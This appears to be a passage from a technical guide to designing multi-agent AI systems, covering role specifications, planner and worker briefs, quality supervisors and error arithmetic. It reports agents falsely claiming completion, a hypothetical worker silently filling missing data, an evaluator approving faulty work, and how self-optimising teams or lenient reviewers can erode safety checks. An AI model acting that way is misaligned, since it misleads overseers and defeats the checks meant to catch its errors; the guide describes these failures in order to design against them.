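Checking each agent separately is also not enough to show that the group is safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a formal counterexample with two agents. One never uses a tool, and the other stops immediately when it runs alone, so each is safe by itself. Together they are unsafe, because a message can lead the second agent to make a forbidden tool call. Hyland and colleagues accept that groups can behave in ways their members don't, but reply that people can at least read the messages between agents. This helps only if someone monitors those messages and recognises the dangerous one.

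### Removing roles to see what they do

Two of the best-known systems that give agents job titles date from 2023, and both imitate a software company. *MetaGPT* has agents follow written operating procedures, and it compares teams with and without a product manager, an architect and a project manager. Each added role made the programs more likely to run and reduced the correction they needed, and the full system scored 3.75 out of 4 for whether its programs ran. However, each added role also brought more model calls and another document for the engineer to work from, so the gain may not come from the role itself.

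*ChatDev* (2023) has seven roles, which *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists as chief executive, chief product officer, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer, designer and tester. *ChatDev* tested removing whole phases of the work, then a technique for reducing invented code details, then the role descriptions in every agent's prompt. Removing the role descriptions hurt performance most. This is a cleaner test than MetaGPT's because the agents stayed. But the descriptions contained more than titles. One told the agent to be a "careful reviewer for bug detection", which tells the model what to look for, and without it the feedback became too general for the programmer to do much with. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that titles alone do little.

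Several later systems lost a lot when their developers removed an agent:

- In *TraceDev* (2026), a coding system, success fell to 13.9 percent without the tester. Without the validator, which looks for requirements that the code has missed, coverage of the requirements fell from 54.8 to 39.9 percent.
- In *PublicAgent* (2025), which analyses public data, reports written without the analysis agent lost 76 to 100 percent of blind comparisons with the full system's reports, depending on the model.
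- In *AdaCoder* (2025), removing the agent that writes prompts lowered coding performance by 16.9 percent on average. The loss was smallest for the strongest models, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o.

These experiments remove an agent's work along with its role. A team without a tester no longer goes through rounds of testing and repair, so its failure shows that testing matters, but not that a separate agent has to do it.

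In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compared a team of agents with assigned roles to the same team without them. The original team had a planner, an executor and a reviewer, and used open-weight models to solve competition mathematics and college science problems. In the role-free version, all three agents received the same prompt, which told them to continue the work. The number of agents, their order, the budget and the grader stayed the same.

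The roles changed how the agents behaved. On the mathematics problems, all three agents gave their own full answer in at most 12 percent of first rounds with roles, and in at least 84.6 percent without them. But the first answers were at least as accurate without roles, and five percentage points more accurate with gpt-oss-120b.

The larger difference came after a wrong first answer. With Gemma 4 on the mathematics problems, the role-free team later corrected 61 percent of its failures, compared with 22 percent for the team with roles. One reason was that the reviewer often withheld approval, so its team submitted fewer answers and received less feedback from the grader. In a further run on 400 problems, Yang and colleagues kept the role prompts but submitted an answer every round, whatever the reviewer decided, and the recovery rate rose from 19.8 to 61.3 percent.

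The grader in this experiment knew the right answers and gave hints, which few real systems can offer. The comparison of recovery rates was also exploratory. Still, the experiment is the best evidence here on what a role adds when the amount of work stays the same. It suggests that a designer should create a separate role when an agent needs different tools or information, a different model, or the power to stop something. If a chief executive and a chief technology officer differ only in their titles, one agent can do both jobs.

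### Letting agents choose their own roles

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, asked whether designers need to assign roles at all. The paper reports about 25,000 runs, although the three series it lists add up to 20,810, with eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. The tasks were synthetic and ranged from a simple security review to disputes between executives with conflicting interests. A separate model scored each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The quality score is the total divided by its maximum:

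$$Q = \frac{s_{\text{acc}} + s_{\text{comp}} + s_{\text{coh}} + s_{\text{act}}}{16}$$

A pilot with eight agents on GPT-4.1-mini compared four protocols, or ways of coordinating the team.

| Protocol | How agents get their roles | What they see before working | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Each chooses its own, in a fixed order | The finished work of every earlier agent | 0.724 |
| Coordinator | One agent assigns them, and the others work in parallel | The coordinator's plan | 0.640 |
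| Broadcast | Each chooses its own after a round of announcements | What the others intend to do | 0.510 |
| Shared | All choose their own at the same time | Roles from previous tasks | 0.503 |

In the main comparison, 16 agents worked on tasks with several dependent phases. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the sequential protocol scored 0.875, 14 percent higher than the coordinator's 0.767. With DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, it scored about 12 percent higher.

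The pilot doesn't really support Dochkina's conclusion that assigning roles in advance is a mistake that copies human limitations. Agents chose their own roles in three of the four protocols, and in two of those they did worse than under a coordinator. The third, which performed best, was the only protocol that showed agents the finished work of others on the same task, and Dochkina credits this information for its success. The study did not include a sequential team with assigned roles, so it can't separate the effect of choosing roles from the effect of seeing finished work.

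A smaller test compared free choice with fixed roles directly, using eight agents and a different setup. With free choice, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.574 to 0.594, about a third of a point on the underlying 16-point scale, while GLM-5's fell from 0.574 to 0.519, or nearly one point. Dochkina infers that a model must be strong enough to benefit from choosing its own role. This is plausible, but two models are not enough to establish a threshold. GLM-5 did gain from the sequential protocol, where it also chose its own roles, so seeing finished work may matter more than who picks the role.

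The scoring also raises doubt, because no humans checked the model's judgements. Dochkina notes that such judges may prefer longer answers, which a chain of 16 agents building on one another's work could easily produce. The study has no single-agent baseline and is a single-author preprint. Adding agents didn't help on simple tasks, where 256 agents scored about the same as 64 and roughly 45 percent of the 256 did nothing.

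The most useful lesson for a designer is to let agents see the finished work of earlier agents where the task allows it, even though waiting for that work makes the process slower. The case for free choice of roles is much weaker.

### Which roles can stay flexible

Dochkina's agents invented 5,006 different role names in teams of eight. Letting agents invent or change roles is mostly harmless when the role only improves the output. In the report on cargo bikes, the planning agent could switch the price researcher to subsidies halfway through. If that made the report worse, a quality supervisor or a reader could notice and send it back.

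A role that restrains other agents is different because the output may look the same if no agent chooses it. Without a safety agent, the work also finishes sooner. Agents in the sequential protocol could also decline to take part when they judged their contribution unnecessary. A safety agent with that option would stay out whenever it wrongly believed an action was harmless, which is when a second check is most needed. If workers can choose their reviewer, they can also choose a lenient one.

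Letting a system adjust its own roles to raise its success rate also tends to weaken restraints. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, such a system would soon start ignoring the reviewer, because doing so helps. This is fine for a mathematics problem, where a wrong submission does little harm. But if the reviewer were approving payments, the same change would send out every payment the reviewer had refused, and the measured success rate might still go up.

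Fixing a restraining role means deciding in advance which agent holds it, when it must act, what it can stop and who can change these terms. Software outside the model then has to enforce them. The agent can still choose how to investigate each case. For example, a quality supervisor can choose different tests for different work, as long as the worker cannot replace the supervisor or skip the review.

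Dochkina proposes a similar scheme in which only humans set the mission and values, the system can propose changes to metrics and audits for humans to approve, and it can adjust its working methods freely. The study doesn't test this scheme. According to the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), practical designs often combine decentralised work with central "circuit breakers" that can halt it. The survey warns that central control can become a single point of failure. Designers therefore also have to decide what happens when the restraining agent is unavailable, and for irreversible actions the safe default is to wait.

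### What to write in a role specification

A role specification is the written description that a developer uses to configure an agent and an auditor uses to check it. Hyland and colleagues suggest listing the inputs an agent accepts, what it returns, its tools and data, what it must report and how others can verify its output. The experiments above add to this list the working procedure, the decisions the agent can make and the feedback it receives. The table applies the full list to the worker that adds the invoice button.

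| Entry | Example for the invoice worker | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Write the page that lets customers download old invoices | Planning agent |
| Prohibitions | Do not release code or alter the tests for who owns an invoice | Humans |
| Procedure | Read the existing billing page, write tests, write the code, run every test | Planning agent |
| Information | The subtask, its criteria and the billing code, but no real customer records | Humans |
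| Tools and permissions | Edit a separate copy of the code and run tests | Humans |
| Model and budget | A named model version and at most 40 turns | Planning agent, within a limit set by humans |
| Output | Changed code, test results and a list of open questions | Planning agent |
| Decisions | Can submit work for review but cannot approve it | Humans |
| Feedback | Receives test failures and the quality supervisor's list of faults | Humans |
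| Stopping | Stops after three failed attempts and refers the task to a person | Humans |
| Records | Logs every command and every changed file | Humans |

The specification for a safety agent would have the same entries, but the planning agent could change none of them.

The prohibitions in a role specification need particular care, because an agent told only what it should do is still free to do the other agents' jobs. In Yang and colleagues' team of agents, the division of labour depended mainly on one clause telling the planner not to give a final answer.

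The output format should be tested with the model that will use it. When Orogat and colleagues required plans in a strict format, Qwen-7B broke the format on 84.7 percent of school mathematics questions, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Yang and colleagues enforced roles through strict message formats, and 8 to 17 percent of runs never finished because the agents used up their allowed retries. The specification should therefore set a retry limit and name the person or agent that takes over when the limit is reached.

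## Setting up planning agents and worker agents

A role specification stays the same from one task to the next, so the planning agent has to supply the details of each task, including what the subtasks are, which must come first and what each worker needs to know. The most detailed accounts of how to do this come from Anthropic, from Cursor, where Wilson Lin has run hundreds of coding agents on a single project, and from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. All three companies are frank about failures, but they are reporting on their own products and ran and graded the tests themselves.

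### The loop, step by step

1. **Read the goal.** The planning agent works out what the user wants and how much effort it deserves. Models judge effort poorly, so Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) recommends putting rules in the prompt. A simple fact gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison gets two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research can get more than ten workers.

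2. **Decompose it.** *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) represents the plan as a graph $D = (S, E)$, where $S$ is the set of subtasks and $E$ records which ones depend on which. Any subtask with no unfinished dependencies can start. The planner needs to look things up at this stage but not to change anything. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, therefore tells its planner to read without modifying anything, and removes the tool that declares the whole task finished.

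3. **Write a brief for each subtask.** For most workers, this is all they will know about the job.

4. **Assign the subtasks.** The planner can choose the workers itself, but in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* a separate component does so, which lets the developer change the pool of workers without retraining the planner. The planner should also keep some work. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) prints instructions that tell a coding agent not to delegate the step it needs next, because it would only sit waiting for the result.

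5. **Collect the results.** Anthropic's lead agent waits for a whole group of workers to finish before it continues. This is simple, but one slow search holds up everyone, and the lead agent cannot redirect a worker that has gone wrong.

6. **Replan.** If a step fails or returns something unexpected, the planner revises the remaining steps. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), planning everything in advance takes fewer model calls on long tasks than deciding one step at a time, but it adapts less well to surprises.

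7. **Stop.** The planner needs both a test for having enough and a limit on how long it can go on without passing that test.

Microsoft's Magentic-One, from 2024, was an early system built around this loop. Its lead agent kept one record of facts, guesses and the current plan, and another of progress. It updated the progress record after each step and revised the plan when the work stalled.

### What a task brief must contain

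Anthropic found that a worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. At first, its lead agent was allowed to give instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both researched supply chains in 2025.

A brief also has to include whatever the planner has already learned or decided. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition's managing agents tended to wrongly assume that their workers could see what they saw. The table shows a brief for the price researcher in the report on cargo bikes.

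| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find current German retail prices for 20 to 30 cargo bikes |
| Purpose | The manufacturer wants to know whether a model under €4,000 would stand out |
| Decisions already made | Include electric models, exclude trailers, give prices with VAT |
| Boundaries | Leave regulation and sales figures to the other workers |
| Tools and sources | Web search and a spreadsheet; makers' and dealers' own pages, not forums |
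| Output | One row per model with price, date and link, and a note of up to 200 words |
| Stopping | Stop after 40 tool calls, and list missing prices instead of estimating them |

The range in the first row follows advice from Cursor. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin found that asking for "many tasks" produced only a few, while asking for "20-100 tasks" made the agents far more ambitious. He also found that prohibitions such as "No partial implementations" worked better than reminders to finish.

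The brief includes little about method. Yan reports that managing agents tend to be too prescriptive, which backfires when they don't know the code well, and Lin warns that a list of specific things to do draws attention away from everything not on it. Orogat and colleagues got large gains from written procedures, but with a much weaker model. A procedure that applies to every task can go in the role specification instead, where a developer can test it.

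### What a worker should return

*SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal assistant built from several agents, in which workers return only their results, not their reasoning. This keeps the planner's context small however much the workers read, but it can also hide problems. For example, a worker that found prices for only 17 of 20 bikes could fill in the other three from last year's catalogue without saying so, and return a spreadsheet that looks complete.

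Cursor's workers therefore write a fuller handoff, covering what they did, where they departed from the brief, what they found and any concerns. The price researcher's handoff might give a status of "partly complete", the location of the spreadsheet, the three missing models, and a warning that two dealers list prices without VAT. The worker on competitors may be using the same dealers, so the planner has to pass the warning on. Yan says models don't do this by default, so it makes sense to include a line in the return format for anything other workers should know.

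Agents should save long outputs to a file and put only a reference to it in the handoff. Anthropic recommends this for code, reports and charts because each agent that summarises another's work may lose information.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* also describes systems in which one agent hands the entire conversation to another, which then takes over. This works well when a customer moves from sales to refunds, because only one agent is active at a time. In a planner-worker team, passing on the whole conversation would fill every worker's context with material about other subtasks.

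### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's system answers questions by searching the web and a user's documents. The lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory because the software cuts off its context beyond 200,000 tokens. After combining the workers' findings, the lead agent decides whether to send out more workers. When it has enough information, another agent matches each claim in the report to a source.

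Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent on its internal research test. One task was to list every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its workers and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

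Anthropic's single agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams used about 15 times as many, nearly four times the number for a single agent. Anthropic also analysed a web-browsing benchmark and found that the number of tokens explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2 percent gain may therefore come from using more tokens. The post doesn't report a single-agent baseline with the same number of tokens.

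Early versions of the system created 50 workers for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and had agents distracting one another with updates. Anthropic added the rules on effort and the longer briefs to address these problems. Instead of running searches one at a time, the lead agent now starts three to five workers together, and each uses several tools at once. This cut research time by up to 90 percent on complex questions. That figure compares the system with its own slower version, not with a single agent.

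### Cursor's planners and workers

In 2025, Anthropic thought most coding tasks had too few independent parts for this approach. Cursor tried it on coding anyway. Its main project in early 2026 was a web browser written from scratch, and Lin describes several designs the team abandoned.

| Design | Why Cursor dropped it |
|---|---|
| One agent with a detailed plan | It lost track of the work and kept announcing success |
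| Equal agents that claimed tasks in a shared file | Agents forgot to release their locks on the file, so 20 agents did the work of one to three, and none took on hard tasks |
| A planner, an executor in charge of workers, and a judge that decided whether to run another round | The slowest worker held up each round, and the plan could not adapt |
| One executor that planned and managed continuously | It had too many jobs, and began to stop at random, do the work itself and claim completion too early |
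| An integrator that checked and merged all the code | Hundreds of workers had to wait for one agent |

In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project but writes no code. When part of the project is large enough, the root planner creates a subplanner that takes full charge of that part and can create subplanners of its own. Workers pick up tasks, work on separate copies of the code, and don't communicate with one another. A worker's handoff goes to the planner that requested the task, which can then plan more work even if it had considered itself finished.

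The system ran for a week without human intervention and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) per hour. Cursor accepted a small, steady rate of errors. When it had required every commit to be fully correct, one typo could stop the whole project, because many agents would abandon their own tasks to fix it and get in one another's way. Accepting errors means the code needs a clean-up before any release, and Cursor calls the browser imperfect.

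Cursor removed both the judge and the integrator, so its final design had no separate quality check. By July 2026 it had added review agents again. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin suspects that these agents were a major reason for the later runs' better quality.

That post compares the old system with a new one on a different task, rebuilding the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual without the original code, the tests or internet access. After four hours, the new system passed 73 to 85 percent of a hidden test suite, depending on the models used, and the old one passed 11 to 77 percent. Every version of the new system later reached 100 percent. Cursor had changed many things at once, including how planners recorded decisions and how agents resolved conflicting edits, so the comparison can't show which change mattered most.

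### Which model should plan

Cursor also tried different models in the two roles. The table combines costs from Lin's post with costs that The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* took from the post's charts. Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own low-cost model, so the company has an interest in the result.

| Planners | Workers | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
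| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

All four runs reached similar quality. Workers used at least 69 percent of the tokens in every run, so the price of the worker model affected the total cost most. The workers cost $9,373 in the run that used only GPT-5.5 and $411 in the run where Opus 4.8 planned and Composer 2.5 did the work. Lin argues that only a few decisions in a large project need the best model, mainly those about design and how to divide the work, and that cheaper models can follow the resulting instructions.

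However, the planner's price is a poor guide to the total cost. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it planned with so few tokens that its share of the bill was slightly smaller. Its workers then used several times as many tokens, which made the whole run more expensive. Designers should therefore compare planners by the cost of the finished job.

Cognition tried the opposite arrangement, in which a small, fast model did the work and could consult a stronger one. It didn't work well, because the small model was bad at recognising when it needed help and what to ask. The arrangement helped when both models were strong. These results offer some support for making the stronger model the planner, since the planner is the agent that has to notice what is difficult.

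### One writer or several

Yan doubts that many agents should edit the same product at once. Every edit involves unstated decisions about style and unusual cases, and agents working in parallel make these decisions differently. In his experience, multi-agent systems work best when one agent makes all the changes and the others search, advise or review. He also points out that projects such as Cursor's browser have a simple test of success, which most real software lacks.

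Cursor's old system had this problem. Two planners would unknowingly build the same thing in different ways, which Lin calls split-brain design. Cursor now tells planners to make design decisions before they delegate, and never to leave the same decision to two parts of the team. Agents record the decisions in shared documents, and the code links to those documents.

Devin can now also split a large job among several copies of itself, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems. But for a first system, Yan's advice is safer because workers that only read cannot overwrite one another. Parallel writers make more sense once each has its own files and a test can check the combined result.

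### Mozi's restricted workers

*Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system of the same name for drug discovery, where a wrong early choice can waste hours of expensive computing. A supervisor first sorts each request and sends simple ones to a single worker. For complex requests, it writes the shortest plan it can within a fixed number of steps, then runs the steps in order. Each worker receives the results of the earlier steps, and after each step the supervisor decides whether to continue, revise the plan or stop because it has enough information.

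Every worker has its own instructions and context. In normal use, software also hides tools outside the worker's role, so a worker that searches the literature cannot start a docking simulation, a compute-intensive calculation of how a molecule fits a protein. A debugging mode shows every tool to every worker. An auditor should check which mode is on.

Cao and colleagues don't let the agents plan long projects freely, because they saw agents drift off course and get stuck in loops. The stages from choosing a protein to refining a molecule follow fixed workflows, with automatic checks on the data between steps and pauses for human experts. In a trial run on Parkinson's disease, an expert overrode the software's choice of where on the protein the drug should attach. In another run, on sepsis, some molecules crashed the final simulation, and the workflow skipped them and lowered their ranking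 without having to restart.

With the larger of two Qwen3 models, Mozi got 33 of 54 classification tasks right on its team's own benchmark, while Biomni, an existing biomedical agent, got 20. With the smaller model, Mozi got 25 and Biomni got 23. The two systems differ in many ways, so these results don't show that restricting the workers' tools improved accuracy. The restrictions are easier to justify as a way to control costs and permissions. Even with them, Mozi's workers tended to repeat failed tool calls.

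### How failures show in the logs

Cursor logged every message, action and command output with a time stamp so it could replay a run. Recording which brief led to which result also helps, because most of the failures below are visible only when the two are side by side.

Two signs of **vague briefs** are that workers with different briefs run the same searches, and that the planner sends a second brief for a subtask it has already assigned. The worker's log may look fine, because the worker did a reasonable job on the wrong task.

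**Duplicated work** can look like high productivity. With Grok 4.5, Cursor's old system made 68,000 commits in two hours, about 70 times the new system's rate. But it also had more than 70,000 merge conflicts, where agents had made incompatible changes to the same code, while the new system had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. Three of the 54 packages in the old system's code handled SQL, the language of database queries. The test score or the count of accepted results is therefore a better measure of progress than activity, which can rise while these stay flat.

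**Workers that lose the overall goal** edit files or research topics outside their briefs. Giving each worker a narrow task prevents some of this, but a worker that knows nothing of the wider project relies on the planner to tell it what matters. The whole team can also lose sight of the goal. Cursor's original instructions told agents to implement web standards, and they spent time on features that few websites use. Each worker was following its brief, so the fault can only be found by comparing the plan with the user's request.

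**A planner that never stops** keeps creating tasks after the results have stopped improving, or repeats the same call with the same arguments. Anthropic saw agents keep searching when they already had enough. A step or token limit ends such a run, and an alert for repeated calls catches it sooner. New models can bring the problem back. Cursor left GPT-5.6 Sol out of its SQLite comparison because the model went into runaway spirals, which the other models had not done.

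Agents can also make the opposite mistake of stopping too early, which no budget limit will catch. Cursor removed its judge when agents seemed to follow instructions reliably, but the executor, now running alone, began to claim completion too soon. Lin blames the number of jobs the executor had, but it was also deciding for itself whether it had finished. A separate evaluator, or a test that the planner cannot change, is a better basis for deciding when the work is done.

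### How much time a team can save

Suppose a job has twelve subtasks of ten minutes each. One agent needs 120 minutes. A team of four workers needs an extra 10 minutes for planning and 15 for merging the results. If the subtasks are independent, each worker does three, and the job takes 10 + 30 + 15 = 55 minutes.

Now suppose six of the subtasks must run in sequence. That chain takes 60 minutes however many workers there are, and the other three workers finish the remaining six subtasks in the meantime. The job takes 10 + 60 + 15 = 85 minutes. For $n$ subtasks of $t$ minutes each, $w$ workers and one chain of $c$ subtasks, the total is

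$$T = P + t \cdot \max\left(c, \left\lceil \frac{n}{w} \right\rceil\right) + M$$

where $P$ is the time for planning, $M$ is the time for merging, and the brackets mean rounding up. With twelve workers, the independent job would take 35 minutes, but the job with the chain would still take 85. The team is faster than one agent as long as the chain has no more than nine subtasks.

These figures assume that the planner starts the chain immediately. If all four workers begin with independent subtasks, the chain starts ten minutes late and the job takes 95 minutes. Waiting for whole groups to finish also slows the job. If all twelve subtasks are independent but one takes 30 minutes, the job takes 75 minutes when the planner waits for each group of four, but 65 when it starts the long subtask first and gives workers new subtasks as soon as they are free.

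The team finishes sooner than the single agent but uses more computation, with 145 minutes of agent time in total compared with 120. The team's total excludes the time workers spend reading background that a single agent would already know.

Mistakes can cancel the time saved. If merging reveals a fault in one independent subtask, redoing it adds ten minutes. If the fault is in the first subtask of the chain, all six may have to run again. The job would then take at least 145 minutes, longer than one agent would have needed without the mistake. Checking the first result before the second subtask starts would take far less time than rerunning the chain.

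## Setting up quality supervision

A quality supervisor can check the plan before work starts, each subtask as it finishes, the combined results of several subtasks, or the final product. Early checks leave less work to redo, but some faults arise only when the parts are combined. The table shows how this would work for the report on cargo bikes.

| Check on | What the supervisor compares | Fault it can catch | Fault it can miss |
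|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | The subtasks with the manufacturer's request | No worker has the job of finding prices | Anything the workers get wrong later |
| Each subtask | One result with its brief | A price has no source | The brief asks for the wrong thing |
| The merge | The results with one another | One part includes VAT and another doesn't | All the workers made the same mistake |
| The final report | The report with the original request | The report never says whether a model under €4,000 would stand out | One of 30 prices is wrong |

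Checking the plan is usually worthwhile, because any fault in it affects every worker. The final check should compare the work with the user's request rather than with the plan.

### What the supervisor may do

A supervisor that can only comment leaves the decision to the worker. This limits the harm from mistaken comments, but the worker can also ignore correct ones. If the supervisor can return work, the worker has to respond, so the designer needs to limit the number of rounds. A supervisor that rewrites the work can fix small faults quickly, but then nobody has checked the new version. Rejecting the work ends the attempt, which suits work that would take longer to repair than to redo. Someone then has to decide whether to assign a new worker, write a new brief or bring in a human.

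For most work, the best default is to return it with a list of specific faults. Comments are enough for matters of taste.

### Tests, rubrics and free judgement

An executable test is a program that runs the work and checks the outcome. A test of the invoice button could click it and compare the downloaded file with the database. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the worker's note is. But a test covers only what its author thought of, and if the worker wrote it, the code and the test may both reflect the same misreading of the request.

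A rubric is a list of criteria that a model scores separately. In its 2026 work on agents that build whole applications, Anthropic found that a model could not consistently answer whether a web page was beautiful. Anthropic therefore gave the model a rubric covering design quality, originality, craft and functionality, with scored examples as a guide. The worker also saw the criteria, and their wording influenced its designs. For example, a phrase about museum quality made the pages look more alike.

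With free judgement, the model decides for itself whether the work is good enough. It may notice a problem that no test or rubric covers, but it can also dismiss a problem it has noticed. In Anthropic's early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then decided they were unimportant and approved the work.

These methods work well together. Tests should come first, because there is little point in scoring the layout of a page that doesn't load. The rubric comes next, then an open question about whether anything else looks wrong. The system still needs a safety agent, since unethical work can meet every quality criterion.

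### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Anthropic's system for building applications over several hours uses most of these checks. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. The planner leaves out technical details because a mistake in them would spread to everything built on them. A generator writes the code and an evaluator checks it.

In the first version, the generator built one feature at a time. Before each one, it proposed what to build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. For the level editor of a video game program, the agreement contained 27 criteria. The evaluator then used Playwright, a tool that controls a web browser, to click through the running program as a user would. It scored product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score fell below a fixed threshold,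 the generator had to revise the feature.

Anthropic asked this system and a single agent, both using Claude Opus 4.5, to write a program that makes retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games did not respond to the controls. The system's program produced a playable game, although one level had a wall that the player couldn't get past. The system cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent.

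Each system ran once, and the engineer who built the team judged the results. The planner had also expanded the request to 16 features, so the two systems were not building the same thing. The single agent did not get an equal budget to make further attempts. The comparison therefore can't show how much the evaluator contributed.

The evaluator's fault reports are better evidence. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped dividing the build into features and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. Building a music production program took about four hours and cost $124. The generator had tested its own work before handing it over, yet the evaluator found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline. In the next round, the evaluator found that the record button didn't record anything.

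The evaluator needed several rounds of tuning before its reports were useful. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed the prompt. Anthropic found tuning the evaluator much easier than making the generator critical of its own work, though the evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly.

### How errors accumulate

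Suppose a job has $n$ subtasks, each with probability $p$ of containing an error, and a single remaining error ruins the job. If the errors are independent, all the subtasks are correct with probability $(1-p)^n$. Without a checker, the job fails with probability

$$P_{\text{unchecked}} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Now add a supervisor that catches a share $d$ of the errors, and assume that the worker corrects every error it catches. An error survives only if the worker makes it and the supervisor misses it, which has probability $p(1-d)$. The job then fails with probability

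$$P_{\text{checked}} = 1-(1-p(1-d))^n$$

A job with ten subtasks and a 5 percent error rate on each fails 40 percent of the time without a supervisor. A supervisor that catches 80 percent of errors reduces the failure rate to 9.6 percent. If the supervisor shares some of the worker's blind spots and catches only 40 percent of errors, the failure rate is 26 percent.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) derives the same two formulas in a theorem on error amplification. It defines amplification as the probability that the whole job fails divided by the probability that a single agent fails, and shows that it is at most $n$ without a checker and $n(1-d)$ with one. The algebra is correct. In the example, amplification is 8.0 without a checker and 1.9 with $d = 0.8$, within the limits of 10 and 2. The exact formulas require the errors to be independent, but the limits hold even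 if they aren't, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities.

However, the theorem doesn't show that using more agents causes more errors. Banu's single agent fails with probability $p$, the error rate for one subtask, but it would also fail 40 percent of the time if it did all ten subtasks at that rate. The theorem takes $d$ as given, so a designer can't use it to predict how many errors a supervisor will notice. Banu rightly doesn't treat the amplification factors that Kim, Gu and colleagues measured, 17.2 and 4.4, as values of these formulas.

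The calculation also leaves out errors in the plan. If the plan is wrong 5 percent of the time and nobody checks it, the failure rate with the better supervisor rises from 9.6 to about 14 percent. The calculation also assumes that the supervisor never rejects correct work, and this assumption can make a large difference.

### The cost of false rejections

In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems, then gave the same solutions to three reviewers. When a reviewer rejected an answer, the solver revised it once.

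| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| Same model as the solver | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b, from another model family | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems | 4% | 0% | 52% |

The reviewer that caught the most errors did not produce the best results. The same-model reviewer rejected 18 correct answers. The solver ignored 15 of those rejections and changed the other three answers, all of which became wrong. If it had changed all 18 with the same result, accuracy would have fallen below 52 percent.

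The gain from gpt-oss-20b is statistically significant, but its lead over the same-model reviewer is not. Tanveer counted unreadable reviews as approvals. This may have lowered both of gpt-oss-20b's rejection rates, because 16 percent of its reviews were unreadable.

The solver may also fail to correct an error after the supervisor catches it. It corrected only 12 of the 27 wrong answers that gpt-oss-20b rejected, or a quarter of all 48 wrong answers. Tanveer cites an earlier study, *Detection Without Correction*, in which 53 to 94 percent of revisions after a flagged error were still wrong.

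The error rate per subtask after one review is therefore

$$p' = p(1-dr) + (1-p)fg$$

where $r$ is the share of caught errors that the worker corrects, $f$ is the share of correct results that the supervisor rejects, and $g$ is the share of those that the worker then spoils. Suppose the supervisor catches 80 percent of errors and the worker corrects them all, but the supervisor also rejects 10 percent of correct results and the worker spoils a fifth of these. The ten-subtask job then fails 25 percent of the time instead of 9.6 percent.

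False rejections matter most when errors are rare. At a 5 percent error rate, a supervisor with the same-model reviewer's rejection rates would reject about 4 wrong results and 33 correct ones per 100 subtasks. With gpt-oss-20b's rates, it would reject about 3 wrong results and 2 correct ones. The first supervisor would catch slightly more errors, but nearly nine in ten of its rejections would be mistakes.

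### How often models share errors

A supervisor's blind spots do the most harm when they coincide with the worker's errors. Let $q$ be the share of subtasks on which the supervisor would overlook an error, and $\rho$ the correlation between its blind spots and the worker's errors. In another theorem, Banu gives the probability that an error occurs and gets through as

$$pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

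Even a moderate correlation between blind spots can remove much of the benefit of a check. With $p = 0.05$ and $q = 0.2$, 1 percent of subtasks get through with an error if the blind spots are independent, so $d = 0.8$. A correlation of about 0.23 raises the share to 3 percent and cuts $d$ to 0.4. At about 0.46, the supervisor catches no errors.

Some correlation between models' errors is normal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. In the paper's regressions, sharing a developer raised agreement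 by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second, so switching to another company's model removes only a small part of the correlation.

Random choice is a low bar, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide. They then calculated

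$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

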